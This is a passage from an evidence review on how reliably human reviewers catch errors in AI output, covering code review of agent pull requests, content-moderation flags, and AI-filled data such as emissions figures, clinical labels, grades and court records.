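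Errors may not be rare in this setting yet. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) gathered 11,048 closed agent pull requests from popular repositories. People had merged only 61% of them. Developers also reject changes that duplicate other work or do not fit the project's plans, so the error share is probably well below 39%. Still, these reviewers reject proposals far more often than Claude Code users, who approve nearly all permission prompts.

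### Can repository data show the effect of rarer errors?

No experiment appears to have varied the share of AI changes that are correct. The closest is Tufano and colleagues' comparison of an AI review that covered 42% of the planted issues with one that covered all of them. It varied the completeness of the AI's comments rather than the correctness of its code. Each developer also saw each kind of review at most once and had no time to learn how reliable it was. Researchers might instead compare projects that use better and worse agents, or the same project before and after its agent is upgraded.

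Comparing projects or periods is difficult because other things change along with the agent. Developers may give a better agent larger tasks and ask it for more changes. Both could make reviewers miss more errors, however rare errors are. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews in which developers of Google's Chromium OS caught a security defect with 374 in which they missed one. Reviewers were less likely to catch the defect when the change touched more directories and when they had done more reviews in total.

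The effect of experience is also hard to interpret. People who have done many reviews may be tired of reviewing, but they may also receive the hardest changes because they know the code best. An upgrade can also change what they review, for example if junior developers begin submitting agent-written changes they could not have written themselves.

Another possible measure is the number of bugs that surface after a merge. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced later bugs to the changes that introduced them. Merged pull requests by agents introduced bugs less often than those by people, but the difference was statistically significant only in the fourth quarter of the projects' development. This is evidence against the idea that reviewers are letting through a lot of bad AI code.

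The number of escaped errors does not show what share of errors reviewers catch, because it also depends on how many proposals are wrong. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and reviewers miss 30% of them, 30 errors escape. If only 40 are wrong and reviewers miss 75%, 30 errors also escape. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know how many wrong changes reviewers stopped. Counting rejections is not enough, because reviewers may also reject correct changes.

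### How tests and small changes help

Developers can find many errors with less effort than the employee who checks customer addresses can. Automated tests run the changed program on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) describes how automated systems now run tests and check for style problems and common coding mistakes, work that reviewers used to do by hand. As in the search model described earlier, fewer errors get through when finding them takes less effort.

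Small changes help because attention fades over a long diff. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites several studies in which reviewers paid less attention to the later parts of a change. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 people reviewed code with two planted defects, and for one of the defects, the position of its file affected how likely they were to find it. An agent that submits 40 lines at a time gives the reviewer less to skim, but splitting one large change into ten pull requests creates ten requests for approval.

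Tests also change which errors reach the reviewer. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 100 changes are wrong, and that tests expose 8 of them, which the agent then repairs correctly. The share of changes that are wrong when they reach the reviewer falls from 10% to 2%, and the tests could not detect the two remaining errors. As a result, the reviewer might catch only 10% of errors instead of 60%, but fewer than two would escape on average, compared with four without tests.

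Passing tests can reassure people about things that nobody tested. In an experiment by Spadini and colleagues, some of the developers who missed a bug said they had assumed the tests covered the unusual cases. Khojah and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a machine had written the change. If the agent wrote the tests too, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

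### Which errors does a diff hide?

In the earlier example, the change should stop the program from merging customers with different delivery addresses. The agent may have misunderstood the request and compared billing addresses instead. The code would still be tidy and match its description, and a reviewer who had not read the original request would see nothing wrong.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) shows this problem with AI reviewers, using five short functions in each experiment. A Claude model found every textbook bug, such as a loop that stops one step too early, in every run. Other bugs could be recognised only with knowledge of the business. Without a written specification, AI reviewers caught these between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on the bug and the model. People who know the business would probably do better, but a reviewer from another team may know no more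 than the model.

A reviewer can also notice a wrong behaviour and approve it because he doesn't know it is wrong. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a Claude Haiku model accepted 28 incorrect changes in one setting and named the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have judged the missing behaviour unnecessary. A human reviewer can ask the author what a change is for, but people seem to do this less when the author is an AI agent. In Zhong and colleagues' data, such requests for clarification made up 31% of reviewers' opening comments on human-written code and 17% of those on AI-written code.

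Faulty logic, by contrast, is visible in the diff. But the line with the base 8 bug looks normal unless the reviewer works out what it does, and extra time does not guarantee that he will. The paid reviewers in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) took a median of 50 minutes per task and still caught far fewer planted bugs than AI models did, partly because some lacked the necessary knowledge.

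The diff does not show code that the agent should have changed but didn't. The company may have a second program that imports new customers every night and merges duplicates by the old rule. If the agent did not change that program, the developer could study every line of the diff without learning that customers will still end up with each other's addresses. He would have to search the rest of the repository for other code that merges customers.

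## What happens when content moderators see a machine's verdict first?

People who see a machine's verdict on a post often follow it even when it is wrong, though how often depends heavily on how the screen presents it. The experiments compare right verdicts with wrong ones, or good labels with flawed ones. None of them made wrong verdicts rare, so any claim about how rare errors affect moderators is an inference from other tasks.

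On a large platform, a classifier scores each new post on how likely it is to break a rule. Software removes some of the clearest cases automatically, as Wikipedia's ClueBot NG does with obvious vandalism. Other suspicious posts go into a queue for human moderators, often with the score or a label attached, and all other posts stay up. The label is in effect a proposal to remove the post, which the moderator approves by agreeing with it, so a moderator who agrees with a wrong label takes down an acceptable post.

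### Rare on the platform, common in the queue

Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day, and 1,000 of them contain threats. The classifier flags 900 of these, along with 0.1% of the acceptable posts, or about 1,000 more. Moderators then receive about 1,900 posts, of which 47% contain threats, compared with 0.1% of all posts on the platform.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to Pinterest, where an AI labels samples of content to estimate how often users see violations. If 0.1% of the content breaks a rule and the AI wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false.

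Every post in this queue carries the verdict "threat", so the error share is the fraction of queued posts that are acceptable. That fraction depends on how many acceptable posts the classifier flags and on which posts the software removes before human review. The table assumes that the 600 posts removed automatically are all real threats.

| | Posts in the queue | Threats among them | Error share |
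|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators see every flagged post | 1,900 | 900 | 53% |
| Software first removes the 600 clearest threats | 1,300 | 300 | 77% |
| A better classifier raises a tenth as many false flags | 1,000 | 900 | 10% |
| Better classifier, and software removes the 600 clearest threats | 400 | 300 | 25% |

Automatic removal takes out cases the machine got right, so the machine is wrong in a larger share of the cases left for moderators. A platform with an excellent classifier can therefore still send its moderators a queue with many mistakes.

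Threats can be rare on the platform but common in the queue. With the better classifier and no automatic removal, nine in ten queued posts are threats. If the prevalence effect applies here, moderators would overlook the rare acceptable posts and remove them. Someone who checked random posts from the whole platform would instead be likely to overlook threats. The 100 threats that the classifier did not flag never enter the queue.

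### When the machine recommends the wrong law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report illegal content and explain why it is illegal. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help with such reports. Their 450 participants were members of the public in Germany, not moderators, but matching a post to a rule is also a large part of a moderator's job.

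Each participant went through a simulated feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones, and had to choose the German legal provision that each illegal post violated. A third had no AI, a third saw one highlighted provision with a short rationale, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted. In both AI groups, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

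| | One recommendation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Chose the right provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 3 min 24 s | 3 min 56 s |

When the AI was wrong, more than half of the people who saw a single recommendation chose a wrong provision, compared with about a quarter of those who saw arguments. When the AI was right, those who saw a single recommendation did slightly better. That difference was not statistically significant, though the study could not rule out a real one.

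The type of error also mattered. Sekwenz and colleagues tested three types: a near miss, such as citing the law on incitement to crime for a post that was hate speech; a related provision that was too broad; and an irrelevant provision. Near misses lowered accuracy the most and irrelevant provisions the least. The arguments helped less against irrelevant provisions, which people were already better at rejecting. This is a bad sign for more capable systems if their remaining errors are mostly near misses.

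Part of the benefit may come from extra information. When the AI was wrong, its arguments favoured the wrong provision, but people could also read arguments about the alternatives. With a single recommendation, they saw only a case for the wrong answer.

Choosing the right provision more often did not improve the rest of the report. Independent raters found the explanations no better with either kind of AI than without AI. When the AI suggested a provision that was too broad, 92% of people who saw arguments chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 82% of those who saw a single recommendation. That difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that weighing arguments made people more restrained.

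Which interface is better depends on the error share. If the accuracy figures in the table stayed the same at every error share, arguments would produce more correct reports only if the AI were wrong more than about 14% of the time. At an error share of 2%, 1,000 reports would include 20 wrong suggestions. People would fail to correct about 11 of them with a single recommendation and about 5 with arguments, but arguments would also lead to about 46 more mistakes on posts the AI had got right. The figure of 46 is very uncertain because it is based on the difference that was not statistically significant.

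The figures would probably also change if most suggestions were correct. Half of the AI's suggestions about illegal posts were wrong, and each person saw only two, so nobody had time to learn to trust it. After hundreds of correct suggestions, people might stop reading the arguments.

### When people treat a label as a verdict

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) studies labels that mark an image as AI-generated. These labels show moderators and users where an image came from, but not whether the post's claim is true or whether the post is acceptable.

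In an online survey, 1,354 people in the EU and the US judged the claims in 24 social media posts. Half of the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and each half contained six true claims and six false ones. One group saw no labels identifying AI-generated images. Another saw labels on all the AI-generated images and no others. For the last group, a third of the posts were mislabelled, with some human-made images labelled as AI-generated and some AI-generated ones left unlabelled.

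People were slightly more likely to reject false claims with AI-generated images when the images were labeled (84.9% of the time, versus 82.1% without labels). But people who saw labels also rejected more of the true claims with AI-generated images. They believed more of the false claims with human-made images too, as if a missing label meant that somebody had checked the post.

People in every group were poor at telling true claims from false ones. Their d′ was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a very small difference that only just reached statistical significance. The criterion averaged 0.47 and did not differ between the groups. This positive value means that people were generally sceptical, because the study's sign convention is the reverse of the one used for sign-off.

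Labels made people more sceptical of some posts and less sceptical of others. These shifts largely cancel out in a single criterion (c) calculated across all 24 posts, so c barely changes. A platform that measured only its moderators' overall readiness to object could likewise fail to notice if they were removing too many flagged posts and passing too many unflagged ones.

The group with mislabelled posts had about the same sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) as the group with correct labels. In both groups, half of the labelled posts made true claims, so the labels could not help people tell true claims from false ones, and the result does not show that a verdict's accuracy is unimportant. In separate discussions with 18 people, many had said they would lose confidence in labels if they noticed mistakes. But people in the survey kept relying on the labels, perhaps because a wrong label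 is hard to spot when AI-generated images look like photographs.

### Suggestions in disputes between customers and merchants

*Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic compliance effect" for moderators' tendency to rely too much on algorithmic suggestions. It cites a 2023 article by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc. That article is about public-sector decisions, so it is not direct evidence about content moderators.

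In an experiment by Li and colleagues, 50 people judged real disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review platform. Some judged alone, and others saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI but that the researchers had prepared from the judgments of real moderators. Without suggestions, people showed several biases in favour of the merchant, the more powerful party. The suggestions reduced most of these biases but strengthened one and introduced another.

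People often treated a suggestion that cited rules or authorities as if someone had already checked it. This resembles automation bias, but the suggestions were meant to be good, so the experiment does not measure how often people would have accepted bad ones.

### Deciding in advance when to trust the classifier

A moderator can also judge a classifier before it acts. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), 240 crowdworkers searched comments by keyword and, in most groups, saw which ones a classifier labeled toxic. They then chose keywords for which they trusted the classifier. Afterwards, it could report a comment it labeled toxic only if the comment contained one of those keywords. A comparison group wrote ordinary keyword rules without AI, which reported every comment containing a chosen word.

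With the crowdworkers' keywords, a larger share of the reported comments were actually toxic than when the classifier worked alone, both on Wikipedia, where comments resembled its training data, and on Reddit, where they did not. The combination also beat the ordinary rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, where the classifier was much worse.

The classifier's output also influenced which keywords people chose. On Wikipedia, where a particular swear word was a good sign of a personal attack, over 60% of those who saw the output picked that word, compared with 37% of those who did not. People on Reddit often use the same word harmlessly, but it was still among the ten most popular choices for those who saw the output, and not for the others. Seeing the output thus improved people's choices where the classifier was reliable but could otherwise mislead them.

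This approach avoids thousands of separate sign-offs, so nobody has to stay alert through a long run of correct verdicts. But a bad keyword affects every comment that contains it. Lai and colleagues also say they once let a version of their classifier report comments on a Reddit forum, but the moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised too many false alarms. Moderators may stop using a machine altogether if too many of its verdicts are wrong.

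### What flags change on Wikipedia

The best field evidence comes from Wikipedia, where volunteers patrol a list of recent edits and *revert*, or undo, the harmful ones. A model called ORES scores each edit by how likely it is to be damaging. Volunteers who switch on a tool called RCFilters see coloured flags next to edits whose scores exceed certain thresholds.

*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) studied 23 language editions of Wikipedia between January 2019 and March 2020. It compared edits that scored just below a threshold for flagging with edits just above it. These edits should be almost equally good, so a jump in reverts at the threshold is probably the effect of the flag. The table gives the estimates for the English edition.

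| Editors | Flag | Reverted just below the threshold | Reverted just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Maybe damaging | 6% | 17% |
| All | Likely damaging | 25% | 47% |
| All | Very likely damaging | 73% | 80% |
| Without an account | Maybe damaging | 14% | 19% |
| Without an account | Likely damaging | 34% | 50% |
| With an account | Maybe damaging | 5% | 14% |
| With an account | Likely damaging | 16% | 45% |

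At the two lower thresholds, the flags had a larger effect on editors with accounts than on those without. Patrollers already tend to be suspicious of edits by people without accounts, so a flag gives them less new information. Patrollers reverted edits flagged "likely damaging" at similar rates whether or not the editor had an account.

The "maybe damaging" flag widened one difference between editors. It raised reverts from 6% to 18% for editors without a profile page, but only from 4% to 7% for those with one. Among people with accounts, a missing profile page usually marks a newcomer.

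The jumps do not show whether patrollers trusted the flags too much. A flag may help by drawing attention to a harmful edit that nobody would otherwise have opened. It may also lower a patroller's threshold for objecting, so that she reverts an edit she would have left alone if she had judged it without the flag. These two effects look the same without a record of which edits patrollers opened.

To find out whether the reverts were justified, TeBlunthuis and colleagues measured the share that a third person undid. For editors without accounts, this share fell slightly at the "likely damaging" threshold, from 3.1% to 2.8%. They take this as evidence that flags made reverts fairer.

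However, flags also led to many more reverts. Out of 1,000 edits by people without accounts, patrollers would revert about 335 if the edits fell just below the threshold and 502 if they fell just above it. A third person would then undo about 10 of the reverts in the first case and 14 in the second. Although each revert was a little more likely to stand, each edit was also more likely to be reverted and then restored. A third person may also be reluctant to restore an edit that carries a warning flag, which would make the reverts look more justified than they were.

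### Does the share of correct verdicts matter?

These studies provide little direct evidence on how people respond as a machine's verdicts become more reliable.

| Study | What people saw | Did the share of correct verdicts vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Sekwenz and colleagues | A legal provision, or arguments about several | No. One was right and one wrong for each person |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | Labels on AI-generated images | Yes, all or two-thirds of posts had correct labels, but the labels did not indicate whether claims were true |
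| Li and colleagues | A suggested judgment in a dispute | No. The study compared suggestions with none |
| Lai and colleagues | A classifier's verdicts on comments | Partly. The classifier was better on Wikipedia than on Reddit, but the comments differed too |
| TeBlunthuis and colleagues | Flags on Wikipedia edits | Only between flags, since a "very likely damaging" flag is right more often |

The Wikipedia thresholds come closest to comparing verdicts with different error rates. Volunteers reverted 13% of the edits near the "maybe damaging" threshold, 45% near "likely damaging" and 85% near "very likely damaging". The flag had its smallest effect on the odds of a revert at the highest threshold, where it is most reliable. Most edits near that threshold already carried a lower flag or were plainly harmful, and in some editions a bot automatically reverts edits above it, so the small effect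 does not mean that people trust reliable flags less.

Feedback probably matters too, because in the reasoning experiments by Jones and colleagues, an assistant's track record had no clear effect without it. A moderator who never hears about successful appeals may therefore adjust little when the classifier improves. As clear violations become rare, she may also widen her idea of what breaks the rules, which people without feedback sometimes do in the laboratory.

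### When people disagree about what is correct

Moderators often have no source that can settle a case, unlike the employee with the customer database, who can usually check whether an address is wrong by opening the customer's email. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, one participant thought it unreasonable for a hotel to say that it did not offer pick-up and drop-off, because hotels usually do. Another saw no problem in the same case, as long as the hotel had made this clear before the booking. Both understood the facts but disagreed about what a customer could expect.

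Communities also set different rules. The swear word in the study by Lai and colleagues was usually part of an attack when it appeared on Wikipedia but was often harmless on Reddit, so a verdict that is right on one site can be wrong on the other. Judging code can also be a matter of taste, but a developer can at least run a test to check whether a program merges two customers it should keep separate.

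Researchers and platforms therefore have to choose a standard. Dobi and colleagues check AI labels against policy experts and a majority vote of three people, and find that most of the AI's false flags concern borderline posts rather than plainly harmless ones. TeBlunthuis and colleagues judge a revert by whether the community lets it stand, which misses unjustified reverts that nobody notices. ORES learned partly from edits by established editors that its makers assumed were harmless. Volunteers labelled its other training examples without seeing who had made each edit, which kept them from judging the editor instead of the edit, but ORES was still biased against people without accounts.

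A moderator's measured catch rate depends on what counts as an error. Suppose 20 of a classifier's 1,000 verdicts are clearly wrong, and a panel would also overturn 50 borderline ones by two votes to one. A moderator who corrects 18 of the clear errors and half of the borderline ones has a catch rate of 61% (43 of 70). If a better classifier makes none of the clear errors but the same borderline ones, her catch rate falls to 50%, although she is reviewing as well as before. Balanced feedback, in which she practises on known cases, would not easily fix this, because a third of the panel rejected the "known" answer in each of the remaining cases.

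## How many errors do people catch in data and records that AI has filled in?

People catch most of the wrong entries that they can check directly against a source, but far fewer of those they need background knowledge to recognise. In the largest experiment, they caught 82% of simple digit errors but only 31% of errors that broke a rule about what to record. They are also less likely to notice a missing entry when an AI has already filled in others. But AI help can make a review more accurate, as it did in a study of court records where the AI quoted its sources.

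These tasks are more like the customer database than code review or moderation is, because a document usually shows what the entry should be. However, in most of the experiments, wrong entries were much more common than the employee's 2 in 100.

### Checking figures against a table

Companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions in tables, and anyone who wants to compare companies has to copy the figures into a dataset. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 people in the US to check such figures. Each of ten screens showed a table from a company's report and a suggested figure for one year and "scope". Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own operations, Scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other indirect emissions, such as those from business travel. Participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect.

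Beck and colleagues presented the figures on the screens as AI-generated, but had chosen them by hand to control which were wrong. They based the errors on mistakes language models had made in the same kind of task. They scored the last seven screens, on which four figures were wrong (57%).

| What was wrong with the suggested figure | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A spelling error, such as a confused digit | 82% |
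| A real figure from the table, but for the wrong year or scope | About 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules for what to record | 31% |

Participants missed almost a quarter of the figures that came from the wrong cell, even though errors were common and the right answer was usually on the same screen.

All three kinds of error could occur in the customer database. An edit might swap two digits of a phone number, or copy the address of another customer with the same surname. It might also record a customer's holiday address when the company stores only permanent ones. The holiday address would match the customer's email exactly, so an employee who did not know the rule would not catch the error by comparing the edit with the email.

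Participants also rejected correct figures when they lacked the relevant knowledge. The suggested figure for a table from the phone company BlackBerry was right, but participants had to know that there are two ways to calculate Scope 2 emissions to recognize this. Only 21% judged it correctly.

Overall, participants judged about 67% of the seven figures correctly. If the four wrong figures were a spelling error, a wrong year, a wrong scope and a broken rule, participants caught about 67% of the errors and rejected about a third of the correct figures, mostly because of the BlackBerry table. Their d′ would then be about 0.9, compared with about 2 for Ines and Paul.

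### Effort, bonuses and attitudes to AI

Beck and colleagues also tested whether extra work discourages people from objecting. Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to type missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was about the same as the other group's. It was slightly higher in a simple comparison (68% versus 66%), but the groups did not differ in a model that adjusted for participants' characteristics.

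The extra work therefore seems to have made people less willing to object, but not clearly worse at judging overall. It may also have prevented some mistaken objections, because people who look for the right value sometimes find that the suggested one was correct.

A bonus for accuracy made no difference. Before the task, half the participants learned that the most accurate 10% would receive £0.75 on top of the basic payment of £1.95, so the bonus was worth an average of 7.5 pence per person. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where a bonus did reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, people earned up to 50 cents for each correct answer. Beck and colleagues suggest that their bonus may have been too small. Trying harder also would not help someone who had never heard of the two Scope 2 methods, and Beck and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the task may have limited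 people more than their motivation did.

Attitudes to AI did predict performance. Before the task, 1,230 participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The pattern remained after Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. But attitudes can't be assigned at random, so something else about the sceptics could explain the pattern.

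The sceptics' higher accuracy may also depend on errors being common. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of errors and rejects 30% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 60% and rejects 20%. When four figures in seven are wrong, the sceptic is right 70% of the time and the enthusiast 69%. If only 2% were wrong, the sceptic would still be right 70% of the time, but the enthusiast would be right 80%. A company that chose sceptical reviewers because of this study might catch more errors, but it would also reject many more correct edits.

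### Entries that the AI left out

If the AI agent overlooks a change of address, the record stays wrong even if the employee judges every proposed edit correctly. The omission does not lower her catch rate, which counts only wrong proposals. To find it, she would have to read the emails that led to no edit, which is the work the agent was meant to save her.

Even people whose job includes looking for omissions find fewer of them when a machine has filled in the rest. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, recruited 18 clinicians, all senior medical students or medical school graduates in the US. The clinicians had to mark every phrase that named a medical concept, such as a symptom or a drug, in a set of hospital notes and link it to an entry in a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. This takes expertise because, for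 example, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, a narrowed heart valve, mental status or a medical student.

In the second part of the study, most of the clinicians started with notes in which software had already marked and labelled about three quarters of the phrases. Three others started with unmarked notes.

| | With suggestions | Without suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions accepted, or the same phrases marked unaided | Over 99% | 89% |
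| Phrases marked where the software suggested nothing | 58% | 74% |
| Compound terms marked where the software suggested nothing | 31% | 64% |

These figures are medians, except for the 99%. One of the compound terms was "RV thrombus", a blood clot in the heart. All the clinicians without suggestions marked it, but only 46% of those with suggestions did.

A group of three is very small, so comparing each clinician with their own earlier work gives better evidence. In the first part of the study, nobody had pre-marked phrases. From the first part to the second, the share of these harder phrases that clinicians marked rose by 4% on average among those who still had no pre-marked phrases and fell by 12% among those who now had them. This difference was statistically significant.

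The clinicians did not notice the change. In a survey afterwards, all of them said the suggestions had made it easier to mark the remaining phrases. One said they had made sure to double-check for unmarked parts, although their share of harder phrases had fallen from 63% to 37%.

The suggestions still reduced the total number of omissions. At the rates in the table, a clinician would miss about 45 of the 449 phrases in the notes with suggestions, and about 66 without them. But nearly all of the 45 would be phrases that the software had also missed, compared with 28 of the 66.

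A doctor who reads the record is better off with 45 omissions than with 66, but the 45 may do more harm when a company uses the record to train its next model. Levy and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which a new model learns from these records to overlook the same things as the old one.

In ordinary sign-off, people would probably find fewer than 58% of the omissions. The clinicians had instructions to mark every concept and had to read the whole note, whereas an employee reviewing a list of proposed edits has no reason to open an email that none of the edits is based on.

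### Do experts catch more?

Experts can recognise errors that other people would not understand, but they don't always use what they know. In the study by Levy and colleagues, 15% of the suggested labels were wrong. The median clinician accepted 17% of the wrong ones and caught 83%, which is close to the catch rate for simple digit errors in the emissions experiment.

One of the clinicians accepted only 8% of the wrong labels and another accepted 58%, even though the second had done better relative to their group in the first part of the study. Many mistakes came from judging a label by a quick look at its name. For a patient with a persistent cough, the software suggested the label "persistence", which in this vocabulary means mental perseverance. Ten clinicians accepted it, although they could have opened its definition with one click.

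The label "AI" can also affect how far experts correct an error. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the five answers were right. The grade was too harsh in one version, where four answers were right and the fair grade was 8, and too lenient in the other, where one answer was right and the fair grade was 2. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an AI system had, before giving their own.

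| Error in the suggested grade | Average distance from the fair grade, "colleague" label | Average distance from the fair grade, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points too low | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 3 points too high | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected an unfairly low grade less when it was labelled as coming from an AI. The exercise and the grade were the same under both labels, so this is direct evidence of automation bias. When the grade was too high, the label made no significant difference.

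The paper reports that the AI label made the distance 22% larger for low grades in a model that adjusts for differences between teachers. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 36%. The unadjusted averages differ by 14%.

Seeing a wrong suggestion seems to have mattered more than who had made it. When teachers believed that a colleague had given the low grade, they still corrected only about half of the 3-point error. Some may have thought the work deserved less than 8, and no group graded it without seeing a suggestion, so it is unclear how much the suggested 5 influenced them.

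Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take strictness as a sign of competence, and so trust a strict AI more than a lenient one. The evidence for this is weak. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after choosing their own grade, and they rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both versions, though the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh.

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an article about the study, reports that teachers who were younger, more educated and more confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The paper makes this claim more cautiously because the ranges of uncertainty for some of these groups overlap. Still, the result fits Beck and colleagues' finding that people who favoured AI caught fewer of its supposed errors.

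In *EduPanel* (2026), Dong, Lin and Lee mixed wrong AI scores with right ones by changing some of the scores by at least two points. Twelve experts with teaching experience first watched 12 teaching videos and scored each on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons and rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5. The instructions warned that the AI could be wrong but did not mention planted errors.

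The main analysis compared 26 planted errors with 80 scores that the AI had got about right, so about a quarter of the scores were wrong. Experts gave an agreement of 1 or 2 to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct scores. If these count as objections, the formula for discrimination gives

d′ = z(44%) − z(10%) = −0.15 + 1.28 ≈ 1.1

and the criterion c is about 0.7. A separate result gives a similar d′. When the researchers compared a planted error with a correct score, the planted error had received the lower agreement 77% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0.

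This is low for experts who had already scored the same videos themselves. Part of the reason is that teaching quality is a matter of opinion, and the experts agreed only moderately with each other before they saw the AI's scores. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off and 29% of those that were two points off.

Experts often disagreed with a wrong AI score but left their own score unchanged. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong, and 17% where it was right. Leaving a score unchanged did little harm in the study, because the expert's own judgment stood. But in the customer database, an employee who doubts an edit and still clicks "approve" puts the AI's version into the record.

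About a quarter of the scores were wrong, and roughly six in ten of the experts' objections were justified. If only 2% of the scores had been wrong, and the experts had objected to wrong and correct scores at the same rates, fewer than one in ten of their objections would have been justified.

### When AI help makes a review more accurate

An AI can also find errors that people miss. In the teaching-video study, one video placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation, but the AI flagged the mistake.

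The strongest evidence that AI help can improve a review comes from debt cases in California. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person does not respond, the court can rule for the company by default, but court staff must first check that the documents meet a series of legal requirements. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County have about four minutes per case, and the files average about 55 pages.

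In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for this task. It states whether the documents satisfy each requirement and quotes the relevant passages, which the user can open on the original page. The researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and asked each to review 12 real cases, either with or without the assistant.

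| | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, averaged over seven requirements | 88% | 94% | 93% |
| Average time per requirement | 49 seconds | 37 seconds | – |

Students with the assistant were a quarter faster and made a little over half as many mistakes. To show which mistakes they avoided, the table converts the reported rates into numbers of cases. Each group made 204 case reviews, and the table covers the five requirements that some cases failed. An error here is a defect in the court documents, whether or not the AI detected it.

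| Requirement (number of defective cases) | Defects caught, without → with | Needless rejections, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment (32) | 29 → 31 | 42 → 23 |
| Debtor's address (19) | 13 → 12 | 25 → 9 |
| Amount requested (18) | 11 → 17 | 13 → 18 |
| Balance owed (14) | 11 → 12 | 26 → 9 |
| Ownership of the debt (6) | 3 → 3 | 22 → 11 |
| All five (89) | 67 → 75 | 128 → 70 |

Most of the improvement came from fewer needless rejections. Students without the assistant often concluded that a document was missing evidence when they had not found it. With the assistant, the share of defects caught rose from 75% to 84%, and the false-rejection rate fell from about 14% to 8%. This raises d′ from about 1.8 to 2.4 and leaves the criterion almost unchanged, which suggests that the students got better at telling sound cases from defective ones, rather than just more or less willing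 to object. The calculation is approximate because it combines different requirements.

The assistant was wrong about 7% of the time on average, ranging from 2% to 13% depending on the requirement. Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of these mistakes but accepted some that students without the assistant would have avoided.

But the students added little to the assistant's own accuracy. Alone, it would have made about 73 mistakes in 1,000 judgments, and students who used it made about 63. If they caught at least half of its mistakes, they must also have overturned at least about 26 correct recommendations. On the amount requested, the assistant alone was slightly more accurate than the students who used it (93% versus 91%). The study is therefore better evidence for giving reviewers AI help than for having a person approve the AI's answers.

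The quotations probably explain part of the success. A student who had to find the date of a last payment could read the quoted page instead of searching 55 pages. In line with this, the students saved the most time on requirements that otherwise meant searching many pages.

However, no group in the study saw recommendations without quotations, so the study cannot show how much the quotations helped. The students also had a checklist and training, and most of the questions had fairly clear answers. Quotations also help more with some mistakes than with others. A quotation can prove that a file contains a payment date, but if the assistant reports that the date is missing, the student still has to search the file to be sure.

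The students used the assistant for only part of an afternoon or evening. Worledge and colleagues warn that people may come to rely on it too much over weeks or months, and they plan a year-long study with the court.

### How common were the errors?

The share of wrong suggestions varied widely between these studies.

| Study | Share of suggestions that were wrong | How people dealt with the wrong ones |
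|---|---|---|
| Goulas and colleagues | 100% | Removed about half of the error in a harsh grade |
| Beck and colleagues | 57% | Caught 31% to 82%, depending on the kind of error |
| Dong and colleagues | About 25% | Caught 44% |
| Levy and colleagues | 15% of labels | Caught 83% (median) |
| Worledge and colleagues | About 7% | Caught more than half |

People did not catch fewer errors in the studies where errors were rarer, but the tasks differ too much for this to be evidence against the prevalence effect. For example, a wrong medical label is easier to spot than a wrong score for pacing.

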